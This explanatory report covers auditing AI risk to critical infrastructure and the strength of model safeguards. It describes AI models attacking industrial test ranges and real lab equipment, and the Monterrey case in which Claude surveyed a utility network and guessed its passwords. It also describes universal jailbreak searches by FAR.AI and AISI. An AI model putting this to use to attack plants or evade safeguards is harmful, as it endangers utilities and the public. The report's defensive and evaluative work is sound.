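An audit of a defensive system should also count false alarms and check that each fix closes the flaw without breaking the software. It should then measure how long the fix takes to reach the computers that need it. An AI system may write a fix in ten minutes, but the computers stay vulnerable until the company installs it, which could take three weeks.

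Detection is easier to test on a range. Auditors can run the same attacks against a security team with AI tools and a team without them, then compare how many attacks each team notices and how quickly it stops them. They can also compare the teams' response times with how long an attack takes. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median speed, an attack that began at 6 p.m. would succeed shortly before 9:30 the next morning. At the speed of its fastest run, the attack would succeed before midnight, so a company whose security staff work only office hours could lose control of its network before anyone saw an alert.

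## How is critical infrastructure checked for AI attacks and AI failures?

An intruder who takes over a waterworks' office network can steal or lock files, and may also be able to reach the computers that run the pumps. Those computers are part of the plant's operational technology (OT), the controllers and software that run physical processes. The Idaho National Laboratory's *Operational Technology Cybersecurity* describes OT systems as the command centre for all critical infrastructure. The processes they run include electricity switching, sluice gates, dams, manufacturing lines, heating and refrigeration, according to The New Indian Express's report of a November 2026 speech by Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre.

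A typical controller is a small, rugged computer that reads a sensor, compares the reading with a target and adjusts a machine. For example, it starts a pump if the water in a tank falls too low. Staff watch the process on screens and send commands through supervisory software called SCADA. A false reading or a malicious command can therefore change the flow of water, heat or current and cause physical damage that restoring files from a backup can't reverse.

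In 2026, an intruder forced open two sets of valves in an Israeli food producer's refrigeration system. Liquid carbon dioxide flooded the compressors and destroyed them. Engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system, partly because the replacement compressors didn't match the originals, according to Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how*.

Attack-style tests are riskier in industrial plants than in offices, partly because plant systems control a physical process, according to *Risk Based Scoping of Adversary Centric Security Testing*. Most tests of AI therefore use a simulation or a laboratory copy of a plant.

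AI can endanger a plant in three ways. An attacker can use AI to break in. An attacker can also target an AI system that the operator relies on, for example by feeding it false data. Finally, the operator's AI can fail without an attack, perhaps because the weather is colder than any in its training data. Testers check for AI-assisted attacks by studying the models that attackers might use and the plant's defences against them. Checking the operator's own AI requires studying how that particular plant uses it.

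### Cooling Tower

AISI built the Cooling Tower range to simulate an attack on an industrial control system. Mythos Preview got stuck in the office part of the network and failed the range in April 2026. Cooling Tower has seven steps, according to Help Net Security, compared with 32 in AISI's office-network range, The Last Ones. AI models still took longer to solve Cooling Tower, so the number of steps is a poor guide to difficulty.

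AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

Three successes in ten attempts don't firmly show that the newer version was better. If the April version also had ten attempts, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in five even between equally good models. But treating the April failure as evidence of safety would have proved wrong within weeks, so an audit should state exactly which version of a model it covers.

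Like The Last Ones, Cooling Tower had no active defenders and gave the model a way in. The model was also not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. In a real plant, an alarm might bring an engineer to the pump before the attack had any effect.

Newer models have broken into Zero Energy, AISI's much better protected office test network. The test included no industrial equipment, but Mythos Preview first got stuck on Cooling Tower at the office systems. Progress against office networks probably brings attackers closer to the controllers behind them.

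### Booz Allen's test on real equipment

A simulation may not behave like the machines it represents, so Booz Allen, an American consultancy that sells cybersecurity services, tested AI models on real equipment in an isolated laboratory in Virginia. The laboratory stood in for a factory and had hundreds of devices, including controllers, a SCADA system, a motor drive and a robotic arm. The models achieved all eight attack goals Booz Allen set, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026).

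In the final test, a model found the robotic arm, took administrative control of it and moved it. In another run, a model broke through the outer defences and was acting inside the control zone just over 16 minutes later.

The models also recovered from mistakes. One model tried to change what operators saw on their screens but edited the wrong version of the display. It noticed that nothing had changed, found the version in use and displayed a full-screen message in the control room. It also discovered that a single SCADA gateway had open, already approved connections to fourteen devices, including every programmable controller it had identified. An attacker who controlled that gateway could send commands to the controllers while making the operators' screens show a normal process, so staff would have no reason to intervene. Plant auditors should check whether staff have a reading that an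 attacker can't change through the same gateway, such as a gauge on the tank itself.

Some defences worked. One controller at first rejected a command to stop, and in one run a local-control setting blocked a remote attempt to start a motor. Firewalls and divisions between parts of the network also slowed the models down, though the models often found a way around them.

The test doesn't show how often such attacks would succeed. A goal counts as met whether the models needed one attempt or twenty, so an auditor would want the number of attempts for each of the eight goals. Booz Allen also declined to name the two models it used, according to InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026), so outsiders can't easily repeat the test. The models had to wait for human approval before they exploited a weakness or did anything with a physical effect.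 The person approving these steps may catch a mistake that would have ended a real attack, but waiting for approval also takes time that a real attacker would save.

The models mostly used default passwords and the devices' own command languages. Many controllers execute commands in these languages without verifying the sender. A skilled engineer could have done the same, but AI reduced the time and the number of specialists needed. A single run combined research, coding and troubleshooting that would usually take several people days.

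Writing exploits for the software inside the controllers is harder. Forescout, another security company, tried this with AI and reported early progress, but said that "substantial barriers remain". Once the AI could run its own code on a device, it produced several working attack programs within minutes. Attackers have little need for such exploits while default passwords still work, but the exploits may become a concern later for operators who fix their passwords.

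### What the Frenos study measured

Frenos, a cybersecurity company, reported in October 2026 that leading AI models produced workable plans for attacking water and power systems about 90% of the time. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* reports a total of 16,980 tests across ten models.

| Type of test | Number |
|---|---|
| Individual decisions | 13,884 |
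| Complete attack plans | 2,520 |
| Simulated runs | 576 |

The 90% applies only to complete plans from the three best commercial models, which scored between 89.5% and 92.9%. The best foreign open-weight model scored 36.2% and the best American one 5.2%. If Frenos divided the plans evenly, each model made about 252 attempts, and a score of 90% would have a random error of about four percentage points, which is too small to explain the gap between the commercial and open-weight models.

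Differences in ability seem a more likely cause of the gap than differences in safeguards, which Yeni Şafak's account links to it. Working safeguards would lower a model's score by making it refuse, yet the highest scores belong to commercial models, which usually have more safeguards than open ones. The gap is also compatible with AISI's finding that open models trail closed ones by only a few months, because scores on a test like this can rise very quickly.

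The larger uncertainty is what counts as a workable plan. Frenos used simulated environments and gave the models information about the systems, so the models didn't have to discover the plant's layout themselves. Frenos acknowledges that some plans left out critical steps or assumed access the attacker didn't have. It also says the study doesn't show that AI can choose targets or carry out attacks without human direction.

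A good plan is only one stage of an attack. Suppose an attacker has a sound plan 90% of the time, gets into the control network 10% of the time and, once inside, causes serious damage 20% of the time. (The last two numbers are invented.) The whole attack then succeeds 1.8% of the time:

0.9 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.018

With the best foreign open-weight model, at 36.2%, the attack would succeed about 0.7% of the time. Better planning matters, but the result depends just as much on the other two stages, which Frenos did not measure. An operator who halves the attacker's chance of getting into the control network also halves the chance that the attack succeeds, whichever model the attacker uses.

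Frenos sells security to the kind of company that would worry about its findings. Its figures are useful for comparing models on one planning task, but they don't show how likely a successful attack is.

### How much knowledge does physical damage require?

An attacker who reaches a controller still has to know which commands to send it. The intruder at the Israeli food plant knew, or found out, which valve positions would send liquid into the compressors. The makers of ZionSiphon, malware aimed at Israeli water treatment plants, were much less successful. They intended it to raise chlorine levels and water pressure, but an error in its check for the right target made it delete itself. The part meant to change the chlorine level only added text to a settings file.

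Help Net Security's account of both cases draws on the security company Kaspersky's review of about forty industrial attacks. According to the account, physical sabotage has stayed rare because few of the many people who want to wreck a plant have worked in one long enough to understand the machinery. If so, a chatbot that can explain an unfamiliar plant could give attackers the knowledge they lack.

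That seems right for attacks that destroy equipment, but attackers need much less knowledge to cause a nuisance or a short interruption. In autumn 2026, hackers turned up the temperature of refrigeration units in French supermarkets and spoiled food. The units were old, open to the internet and protected by default passwords, and Horne said it was not an AI attack. Attackers also disrupted water utilities in at least seven American states over about six months, causing flooding and a loss of pressure. Another attack stopped a British gas-turbine plant for four days. Nobody has publicly attributed these incidents to AI either.

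Tests should cover both attacks that interrupt a process and attacks that cause lasting damage. Asking a model to interrupt a process shows whether it can find an exposed controller and send a command. A model that passes only this easier test is still a threat to a plant with default passwords. To find out whether a model understands the machinery, testers can ask it to cause lasting damage on expendable equipment or in a good simulation.

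### The water utility in Monterrey

The clearest public case of an attacker using AI against a water supply comes from Mexico. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker broke into several Mexican government bodies using Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models. The security company Gambit recovered a large collection of the attacker's files and asked Dragos, which specialises in industrial security, to examine the files concerning Monterrey's water and drainage utility.

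Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes more than 350 items, most of them attack scripts written by AI. In January the attacker got into the utility's office network and told Claude to survey it. Claude found a server that linked the office to the industrial systems, recognised that it might lead to the water equipment, and saw that its login page required only a password. Claude then read the manufacturer's documentation, made a list of likely passwords and tried them automatically. None worked, and Dragos found no further sign that the attacker had reached the industrial systems.

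The attacker was originally looking for data to steal and showed no real knowledge of industrial equipment. Claude supplied that knowledge within hours of getting access to the network. Of the stages above, AI helped with identifying the target and planning the attack, but a decent password stopped the attacker from getting in.

Dragos concludes that AI made industrial systems easier for attackers to find but did not give them new ways to attack. It had not seen attackers use AI to disrupt infrastructure autonomously. These findings are useful evidence against the more alarming claims, particularly because Dragos sells protection and could gain from exaggerating the threat. But the attacks it describes used last winter's models, before Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower, and one failed attempt doesn't show how often others would succeed.

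Dragos also argues that passwords and firewalls are not enough, and that operators need to watch their industrial networks for intruders. The case is stronger evidence for passwords than for monitoring. Monitoring still matters because a password will fail somewhere, and an attacker with AI leaves defenders less time between the first break-in and an attempt on the machinery.

Horne expects Britain to face AI attacks on its critical infrastructure by 2028. In its annual report, published on the day he spoke, the NCSC says AI is more likely to improve and expand existing methods than to find new vulnerabilities. The evidence from Monterrey and Booz Allen fits that forecast. An auditor with two days at a plant should probably look first for default passwords, controllers anyone can reach from the internet, and gateways with standing connections to many devices.

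### Auditing an AI that forecasts demand

Infrastructure operators also use AI. RAND's *AI monitoring and threat modelling in the UK's critical national infrastructure* lists predictive maintenance, infrastructure monitoring, operational decisions and demand forecasting among the uses of AI in energy and water.

Errors in an AI model's forecast of electricity demand, for example, can lead to power cuts even though the model doesn't control any equipment. The electricity that power stations put into a grid has to match what customers take out, and some power stations take hours to start, so the grid's operator schedules them in advance, based on a forecast. If the forecast is too low, the operator relies on a reserve of extra generation, and if that runs out, some customers lose power.

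Suppose a grid operator called Tarn buys its forecasts from an AI supplier. Demand on a winter day is 10,000 megawatts (MW), and Tarn keeps 800 MW in reserve. Tarn claims that the forecasting system can't endanger the supply. (Tarn and its numbers are invented.)

The auditors first ask for an inventory of Tarn's AI systems, listing each one's supplier, version and input data, every system that receives its output, and the person responsible for its risk. Tarn's list contains the forecasting model and a maintenance tool. The auditors trace the data and find that the forecasting supplier gets its temperatures from another company's AI weather model, which nobody at Tarn had recorded.

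They then establish what role the forecast plays in decisions. Tarn's policy describes it as advice, and the control room can overrule it. According to the records, staff accepted 1,090 of last year's 1,095 forecasts unchanged. The forecasts may have been good, or staff may have stopped checking them. To find out which, the auditors set up an exercise with ten forecasts that contain serious errors. If staff catch only two of them, the AI is in practice making the decision, and the audit should treat it that way.

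### Bad data and manipulated data

The forecasting model depends on weather forecasts and recent meter readings. Suppose each degree of cold adds 150 MW of demand. If the temperature feed reads three degrees too warm, the demand forecast will be 450 MW too low. Either a fault in the feed or an attacker could cause this error.

Auditors can test for both AI attacks and AI failures by altering copies of the weather data and recording how the forecast changes and whether anyone notices. A simple check for impossible values would miss a temperature that is wrong by three degrees, because it still looks plausible. Comparing two weather sources would catch the error, unless both use the same data.

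Auditors need to judge accidents and attacks separately, though. For an accident, they can estimate how often the feed fails and the usual demand at the time. An attacker can wait for the coldest evening of the year, so auditors should assume an attack will come at the worst time.

False data has already misled operators. According to Help Net Security's account of industrial sabotage, American agencies have tracked a group, which they believe is linked to Iran, that connected to exposed controllers and altered the figures on operators' screens. If Tarn's forecasting model took its readings from such a system, it would use the false figures too. The same account describes fast16, sabotage software from about 2005 that corrupted the results of engineering simulations without touching any machinery. Engineers made decisions based on the wrong numbers and saw no sign of a problem. An attack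 on a forecast could work in much the same way.

An attacker could also change the archive of past readings that the model learns from. The model would then learn the wrong relationship between cold and demand, even though today's data would be correct. The auditors should find out who can edit the archive, then train a second model on a protected copy and compare the two models' forecasts.

### Rare conditions

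The supplier reports that its forecasts are wrong by about 2% on average. But a yearly average can be low even if the errors are large on the few days when they would be most dangerous. If the error is 1.9% on 360 days and 12% on the five coldest, the average is still about 2%.

The auditors can test the model on rare conditions by training it without the coldest weeks on record and then using it to forecast demand for those weeks. The hypothetical results below assume that demand is 10,000 MW each day and that every error makes the forecast too low.

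| Conditions | Forecast too low by | After using the 800 MW reserve |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 190 MW | Enough power |
| Ordinary day, temperature feed 3°C too warm | 640 MW | Enough power |
| Extreme cold | 1,200 MW | 400 MW short |
| Extreme cold, temperature feed 3°C too warm | 1,650 MW | 850 MW short |

Tarn's reserve is large enough on an ordinary day even if an attacker manipulates the forecast, but it runs short in extreme cold without any attack. A security test that used only typical days would have missed this shortage.

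This method can only test conditions that have happened before. A new data centre or a record heatwave may have no precedent in the archive, so auditors also need invented scenarios. The model should flag input that is unlike its training data, and the control room should have a rule for responding, such as scheduling an extra power station, because waiting for a clearer forecast could leave too little time to start one.

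### Losing the supplier

Tarn could lose its forecasts because the supplier has an outage, goes bankrupt or withdraws the product. Tarn might also have to cut the connection itself, since operators often want to isolate their systems from outside networks during a cyberattack. Isolating the systems would also cut off any forecasts that come from the supplier's servers.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) addresses this problem for operational technology in general. It advises operators to write a business case for each connection, including whether it would create a dependence on outside services that makes isolation harder in an incident. It also advises them to document their decisions in enough detail for someone to audit the reasoning. An auditor can ask Tarn for this document. If none exists, Tarn has probably never decided whether it could manage without the supplier.

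Tarn's fallback is an older statistical method that runs on its own computers and is wrong by about 4% on average. On a 10,000 MW day, its average error is about 200 MW larger than the AI's, so Tarn should hold more reserve whenever it uses the older method. The auditors should also check how the fallback performs in extreme cold and confirm that it doesn't rely on the same temperature feed as the AI, since manipulating a shared feed could disable both.

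A fallback is safe only if people can switch to it in time. Suppose Tarn must send its schedule to power stations by noon. The AI's forecasts go wrong at 9 a.m., staff notice at 11:30, and the older method takes two hours to set up and run. The replacement forecast is ready at 1:30 p.m., an hour and a half late, even though every part of the plan worked.

RAND warns that workers can lose skills as they come to depend on AI. The most direct way to check for this is to turn the forecasting system off for a day, with extra reserve standing by, and have the ordinary shift forecast using the older method. If only one engineer close to retirement knows how to run that method, Tarn doesn't have a reliable fallback.

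NATO's 2026 Locked Shields exercise offers a good way to score such a drill. The SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training body, built a working power generation system for it with nearly 70 physical control devices. Computer Weekly's *Sans Institute preps live systems for Nato cyber exercise* explains that the 16 defending teams had to stop the attackers while keeping the power on and staying in control of the equipment, so a team that shut down the turbines to cut off an intruder would not have met the goal. Tarn's auditors should also measure how much power customers would have received, as well as how quickly staff noticed the problem.

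Much of this is easier to arrange before Tarn signs a contract. *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure*, a December 2026 paper from the British technology trade body techUK, says that most infrastructure organisations buy their AI rather than build it, so the purchase is a good time to ask for evidence. Tarn could require the supplier to share test results for extreme weather, allow outside testing and give notice before it changes the model. techUK wants suppliers and buyers to reuse such evidence, which would save money. But a test of the supplier's model can't show whether Tarn's staff check the forecasts or how much reserve Tarn holds, so each operator still needs to do some testing of its own. techUK also recommends ongoing monitoring, because both the model and the grid will change after the audit.

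### The Energy Department's testbeds

Few utilities have the equipment or specialists to test their own AI systems by attacking them. The US Department of Energy and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory have built two testbeds that could help.

The first, Mjölnir, lets utilities, suppliers and researchers upload an AI model and run attacks on it. It measures how easily an attacker can manipulate the model or extract sensitive information, according to FedScoop's *DOE launches AI testbed to evaluate models for energy operations*. Tarn could use it to compare two forecasting models before buying one. If false temperatures shifted one model's forecast by 450 MW and the other's by 150 MW, Tarn would have a good reason to pay more for the second. The comparison would cover only the attacks Tarn tried.

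Stormbreaker, which followed in July 2026, tests large language models and AI agents in power systems and operational technology. Suppose Tarn wants an agent to read the forecast, check which power stations are available and propose a schedule. The agent's behaviour would depend on its instructions and tools as well as the model, as the U.S. Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) points out. An ordinary benchmark compares models on fixed tasks and keeps everything else the same.

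Stormbreaker offers two ways to extend a test. In configuration transfer, testers change one or more parts of the set-up, such as the instructions, the tools or the simulated grid, and measure the effect. For example, they might let the agent send a schedule directly to power stations and see whether its mistakes become more serious. In limit discovery, they make a scenario harder until the agent fails. They could remove power stations one at a time until the agent proposes a schedule that would leave customers without power.

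Limit discovery is especially useful to an operator because it finds the point where the agent fails, so the operator can plan around it. If the agent can handle the loss of two power stations but not three, Tarn can tell staff to take over after the second is lost. However, testers need repeated runs at each level of disruption to find that point.

The number of test runs grows quickly as options are combined. Three sets of instructions, four combinations of tools and five grid conditions make 60 configurations. To rule out a failure rate above 5% in each with 95% confidence, testers would need 59 runs per configuration without a failure, or 3,540 in total. Tarn would do better to decide which configurations it intends to use, test those thoroughly and prohibit the rest.

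The Energy Department says operators can use Stormbreaker to study AI for both attack and defence. NLR, an American national energy laboratory, also studies both. It tests AI tools for energy systems on its own cyber range, and its red teams study how models could scan networks, find devices and write exploits for industrial equipment.

### When many operators depend on one supplier

Suppose Tarn fixes every problem the auditors found, and nine other grid operators that buy forecasts from the same supplier each pass their own audits. Every audit could be correct and still miss the possibility that all ten systems will fail at the same time.

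Suppose ten operators use forecasting systems from the same supplier, and each system fails on 1% of days. If the failures are independent, two or more systems fail on the same day about 0.4% of the time, or once or twice a year, and all ten practically never fail together. If every failure comes from the supplier, all ten fail together on 1% of days, or three to four days a year. Each operator sees the same failure rate in both cases, so it can't tell them apart from its own records.

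Simultaneous failures are worse because fallbacks may depend on each other. Tarn might plan to cover a bad forecast by buying emergency power from a neighbouring grid, but if the neighbour has the same bad forecast, it will need the power itself.

The refrigeration attacks of autumn 2026 involved no AI, but they show how shared technology can spread a problem. The vulnerable equipment was used across Europe, and NCSC staff worked through the night to contact British organisations that had it. With a list of users, they could have started calling at once. AI suppliers are harder to trace, because an operator may buy a product without knowing whose model it uses.

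Failures also spread between sectors. A power cut can stop water pumps and telephone networks, and the engineers restoring the power may need those networks to talk to each other. An auditor at a waterworks might find a good fallback for the plant's AI but not check whether the local power grid has a fallback for its AI.

RAND Europe is working with AISI on a way to monitor these risks across Britain's critical infrastructure. Its researchers are using detailed evidence from the energy and water sectors, with further analysis of food and telecommunications. They plan to measure how much an organisation relies on AI, what makes that reliance fragile (such as heavy reliance on one supplier or a loss of staff skills), and how well developed the organisation's protections are.

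These are worth measuring separately because an operator that uses AI everywhere but can run without it may be safer than one that uses a single AI system and has no fallback. The framework isn't finished, and RAND reports that little is known about where infrastructure operators use AI or how much they depend on it. Indicators like these can identify a fragile organisation, but they don't estimate how likely it is to fail. If operators supply the answers, somebody will also need to check them, since Tarn would have reported that staff review every forecast.

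techUK wants the government to map where infrastructure operators use AI and who is responsible for it. It also wants AI failures to go through existing systems for reporting incidents, so that operators don't have to report twice. It prefers to leave oversight with the regulators for each sector, who know the equipment best. But an energy regulator may never hear that a water company had the same fault a week earlier, so techUK also asks regulators to agree on shared expectations. techUK's members include AI suppliers, who would have an easier time with one set of expectations than with several.

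A complete map would need careful protection, because it would also show an attacker which supplier to target. Regulators could keep it confidential and give each operator only the part that affects its own plans.

The regulators could then use the map to choose which failures to rehearse. An operator can test only its own response to losing a supplier, but a regulator could have all ten grid operators switch to their fallbacks during the same simulated cold spell, with the local water and telephone companies taking part. If six of the ten planned to buy emergency power from the same neighbour, the exercise would reveal this before a real failure.

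## Do the safeguards hold?

AISI's runs on Zero Energy and Active Site's laboratory trial both used AI models with some or all of their safeguards turned off. Someone who wants to misuse a closed model normally has to get past those safeguards first. Finding a dangerous capability therefore isn't enough to determine the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with safeguards in place.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) explains how a developer could estimate that risk by measuring how long an attacker takes. Suppose a harmful project takes 30 weeks without AI and 20 weeks with an unrestricted model. (These numbers and the ones in the next paragraph are invented.) If the attacker spends eight weeks getting past the safeguards, the project takes 28 weeks and AI saves only two. If getting past them takes more than ten weeks,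 the attacker would finish sooner without AI.

The developer then estimates how many people would persist for that long. Suppose 10 people would spend 30 weeks, 12 people would spend 28 weeks and 40 people would spend 20 weeks. The unrestricted model adds 30 attackers, while the same model with safeguards adds two. Experts have to estimate how long people would persist, and their estimates are hard to check. The calculation also changes if someone finds a way past the safeguards and shares it, because the safeguards may then delay the next attacker by an afternoon instead of eight weeks.

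### What each layer should stop

A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to answer a request that its safeguards should block. Developers use several layers of protection, partly because a jailbreak that defeats one layer may fail against another. The layers below are based on those of the hypothetical developer that Clymer and colleagues describe.

| Layer | What it should stop | What an auditor can check |
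|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Plain requests for dangerous help | Whether the model still refuses when skilled testers press it |
| Filters on requests and answers | Harmful exchanges that the model itself doesn't refuse | The share they catch, and whether every version of the product has them |
| Identity checks and vetted access | Anonymous users, and banned users who return | Whether testers can get in under false identities |
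| Account monitoring and bans | People who keep trying until something works | How many attempts an account gets before someone acts |
| Response, such as rewards for reported jailbreaks, fixes and reports to the police | Repeated use of a known jailbreak | The time from a report to a tested fix |

Adding layers of safeguards helps less when they fail on the same requests. Three filters that each miss 10% of harmful requests will together let through only 0.1% if their misses are independent, but 10% if they all miss the same requests. An auditor should therefore test the layers together as well as one at a time.

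### Four ways to measure their strength

The simplest measure is the share of harmful requests that the product answers. Testers need a list of requests with little legitimate use and a rule for what counts as an answer. Clymer and colleagues suggest scoring each response from 0, for no help, to 1, for a response as helpful as the unrestricted model's.

Even if a low share of attempts succeed, a lot of risk can remain if people can keep trying. Suppose a filter blocks 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent. Someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. If the developer closes their account after five attempts, the chance falls to 5%.

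Testers therefore also measure how much time or money it takes to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on a wide range of harmful requests. In the method that Clymer and colleagues propose, each member of a red team records how many requests they get answered over time. Banning their accounts would interrupt the test, so the developer instead tells them when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty, based on how long a separate team needs to get around the identity checks.

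The remaining measures are how quickly the developer repairs a weakness and how often the safeguards refuse legitimate requests. Improving one can worsen the other, as happened with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. US government controls forced Anthropic to withdraw the model in June 2026 after a report of a narrow jailbreak. The Commerce Department lifted the controls after 18 days, and the model returned on July 1 with a new filter. According to the security company F5, Anthropic says the filter blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of tests but also flags some legitimate coding requests.

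Anthropic objected to the withdrawal, arguing that every deployed model has narrow jailbreaks of this kind. A report that testers "found a jailbreak" is of little use without some indication of its severity. Anthropic published a draft severity scale when Fable 5 returned. The Frontier Model Forum has since released the first version of a common framework for rating attempts to get past cyber safeguards, according to Business Standard's *Explained*.

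### FAR.AI's comparison of four models

Developers usually describe their safeguards in their own terms, which makes it hard to compare companies. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) ran the same attacks against four leading models in July 2026. The researchers work with FAR.AI, an AI safety non-profit.

The researchers used 360 harmful requests, 72 for each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Software generated 1,000 random combinations of jailbreak techniques, most adapted from public sources, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500. The researchers first tried each combination on eight requests per area and dropped those that failed on more than half. They tested the remaining combinations on 24 new requests per area, then on all 72. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if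 it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one area.

| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | 63 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations | 385 | 231 | 0 | 0 |
| Cost of finding one by random search | about $58 | about $278 | over $14,200 if one exists | over $14,200 if one exists |

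The exact prices depend on the method. The figures for Grok and Gemini are the money spent on queries divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. A second calculation discounts near-duplicates and includes the cost of confirming that a jailbreak is reliable. Outside biology, it gives $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini, depending on the area. The estimate for Gemini in cyber rises to $6,200 if the attacker skips the cheap early tests. None of these choices changes the ranking of the models.

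All the prices are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, and they cover only the queries, not the cost of replacing banned accounts. The comparison therefore mainly tests refusals and filters.

Timm and colleagues think the two stronger models benefit from more than a year of work on layered defences. They say other developers could fix the weaknesses the team found by adopting publicly described methods that competitors already use. FAR.AI has turned this into a minimum standard that requires models to resist a set of widely available attacks. The standard can identify models with clear problems, but a model that passes may still be vulnerable to attacks outside the set.

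Random search found no universal jailbreak for biology on any of the four models. That fits the effort developers have put into this area, but the automatic marking may also have missed universal jailbreaks. When people checked a sample of the marking, they found that it had missed a third of the successful jailbreaks in biology. If it missed them evenly, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score about 67%, too low to count as universal. The marking still identified ten universal jailbreaks for biology, which the expert combinations produced on an earlier model, Grok 4.3.

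The study also didn't check whether the answers were accurate or would help anyone cause harm. Earlier research suggested that jailbreaks make a model's answers worse, but Timm and colleagues cite newer work in which this effect disappears as models become more capable.

### What a failed search establishes

FAR.AI's failure to find a universal jailbreak on Fable 5 or Sol is evidence that cheap, widely available attacks seldom work against them. With no successes in 1,000 random attempts, the 95% upper limit on the share of technique combinations that work is about 0.3%. But the techniques can form more than 100 million combinations, so about 300,000 working ones would still be consistent with that limit. Many of those would be minor variations on each other, and the true number may be zero, but the search can't rule them out.

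FAR.AI's search also left out methods that repeatedly adjust an attack in response to the model's behaviour. These can be more powerful but usually cost more. FAR.AI's summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), says the result is "not a certificate of safety".

This particular search would cost at least $14,200, but a different method could be cheaper. A determined individual could afford $14,200. Clymer and colleagues define a novice attacker as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend.

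### What AISI's experts have found

Red-teamers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) spend longer on each system and develop new attacks when the known ones fail. In December 2025, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* said they had found universal jailbreaks in every system they had tested. The answers they obtained were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

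The same report contains the best-known evidence that safeguards have improved. AISI compared two leading models, released six months apart, on requests related to biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to get past the first model's safeguards and more than seven hours to get past the second's, roughly 40 times as long. The expert exploited a publicly known weakness in the first model but needed a new attack for the second.

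That is real progress, though comparing two models in one well-defended area can't establish a general trend. Seven hours is less than a day's work for one expert, even if a novice would need far longer. AISI found much less improvement in some companies' models and in areas other than biology.

In February 2026, AISI announced an automated method that finds universal jailbreaks in even the best-defended systems. That spring, its experts took six hours to develop one for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, according to The Decoder. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from verifying the final version. Without outside confirmation that the fix worked, an auditor couldn't record the weakness as repaired.

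AISI also found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before the launch of GPT-5.6, some within hours. Penligent, a security company that reviewed OpenAI's account of the tests, reports that OpenAI reproduced and fixed the specific attacks. AISI expected further work to uncover similar ones.

FAR.AI's search of GPT-5.6 Sol found nothing, which is consistent with this. OpenAI had repaired the reported weaknesses by then, and FAR.AI used ready-made attacks, while AISI's experts invented new ones. Sol appears well protected against known techniques but much less so against a skilled team with plenty of time.

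OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks significantly better than Sol, including during longer tasks. An auditor could check this by giving the same experts the same requests and comparing how long they need to jailbreak each model.

### The burden on legitimate users

A security engineer looking for weaknesses in her company's website sends a model much the same request as a criminal who wants to break in. Biologists who study dangerous viruses also send requests that resemble harmful ones. AISI notes that safeguards are easier to build for kinds of misuse that resemble few legitimate uses.

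Developers can respond to a suspicious request without refusing it. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* that Fable 5's safeguards sort cyber requests into those to allow, monitor or block. The filter that Anthropic added in July sends suspicious coding requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so legitimate users who trigger it still get an answer, though perhaps a worse one.

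The average rate of wrongful refusals can hide how badly the safeguards affect specialists. Suppose one request in 1,000 comes from a security researcher, and a filter wrongly blocks half of those requests and no others. The overall rate is only 0.05%, even though the product is much less useful to the researchers. Auditors should measure refusals separately for biologists and security researchers, using real examples of their work.

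Vetted access is meant to solve this problem by giving specialists a less restricted version of the model than other users get. The developer first checks who they are, where they work and why they need it. Companies differ on when to use vetted access. In spring 2026, Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to a small group, while OpenAI offered GPT-5.5 to the public through ChatGPT. The two models did about equally well in AISI's cyber tests.

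Vetting users also creates new weak points. An attacker who steals a vetted account may not need a jailbreak, and an approved user can misuse the model or share a login. An audit should include testers who apply for access under false identities, and experts should assess methods that would be illegal to try. The audit should also check how quickly the developer can withdraw access.

The auditors should also count the legitimate applicants the developer rejects, especially those from small institutions, and check how long the others wait for approval. If it takes two months, a researcher with an urgent vulnerability to fix will probably use another model.

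### Switching to the least protected model

People with harmful intentions can also switch models. By FAR.AI's averages, the cheapest universal jailbreak among the four models costs $58, on Grok. That minimum would stay the same if Anthropic made Fable 5 ten times harder to break, but would rise to $278, on Gemini, if Grok became as hard to break as Fable 5.

This comparison assumes that all four models would be equally useful to the attacker, but a poorly protected model is of no use to them if it can't do the dangerous task. An auditor should first establish which available models can do the task, then compare the safeguards on those.

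More capable models aren't reliably better protected. AISI found in results from a public contest that capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack. F5 (2026) reports a similar pattern in its July rankings. The latest flagship models mostly scored between 38% and 53% on capability, but their security scores ranged from 16.25 for Grok 4.3 to 93.08 for Claude Sonnet 5.

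A developer could also use a competitor's weaker safeguards as an excuse, arguing that its own poor safeguards add little risk because attackers can already go elsewhere. Each company might be right about its own product, but if they all reasoned this way, none would have to improve. An auditor can avoid this problem by keeping its findings on how well the safeguards work separate from any claim about what attackers could do with other models.

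### When anyone can download the model

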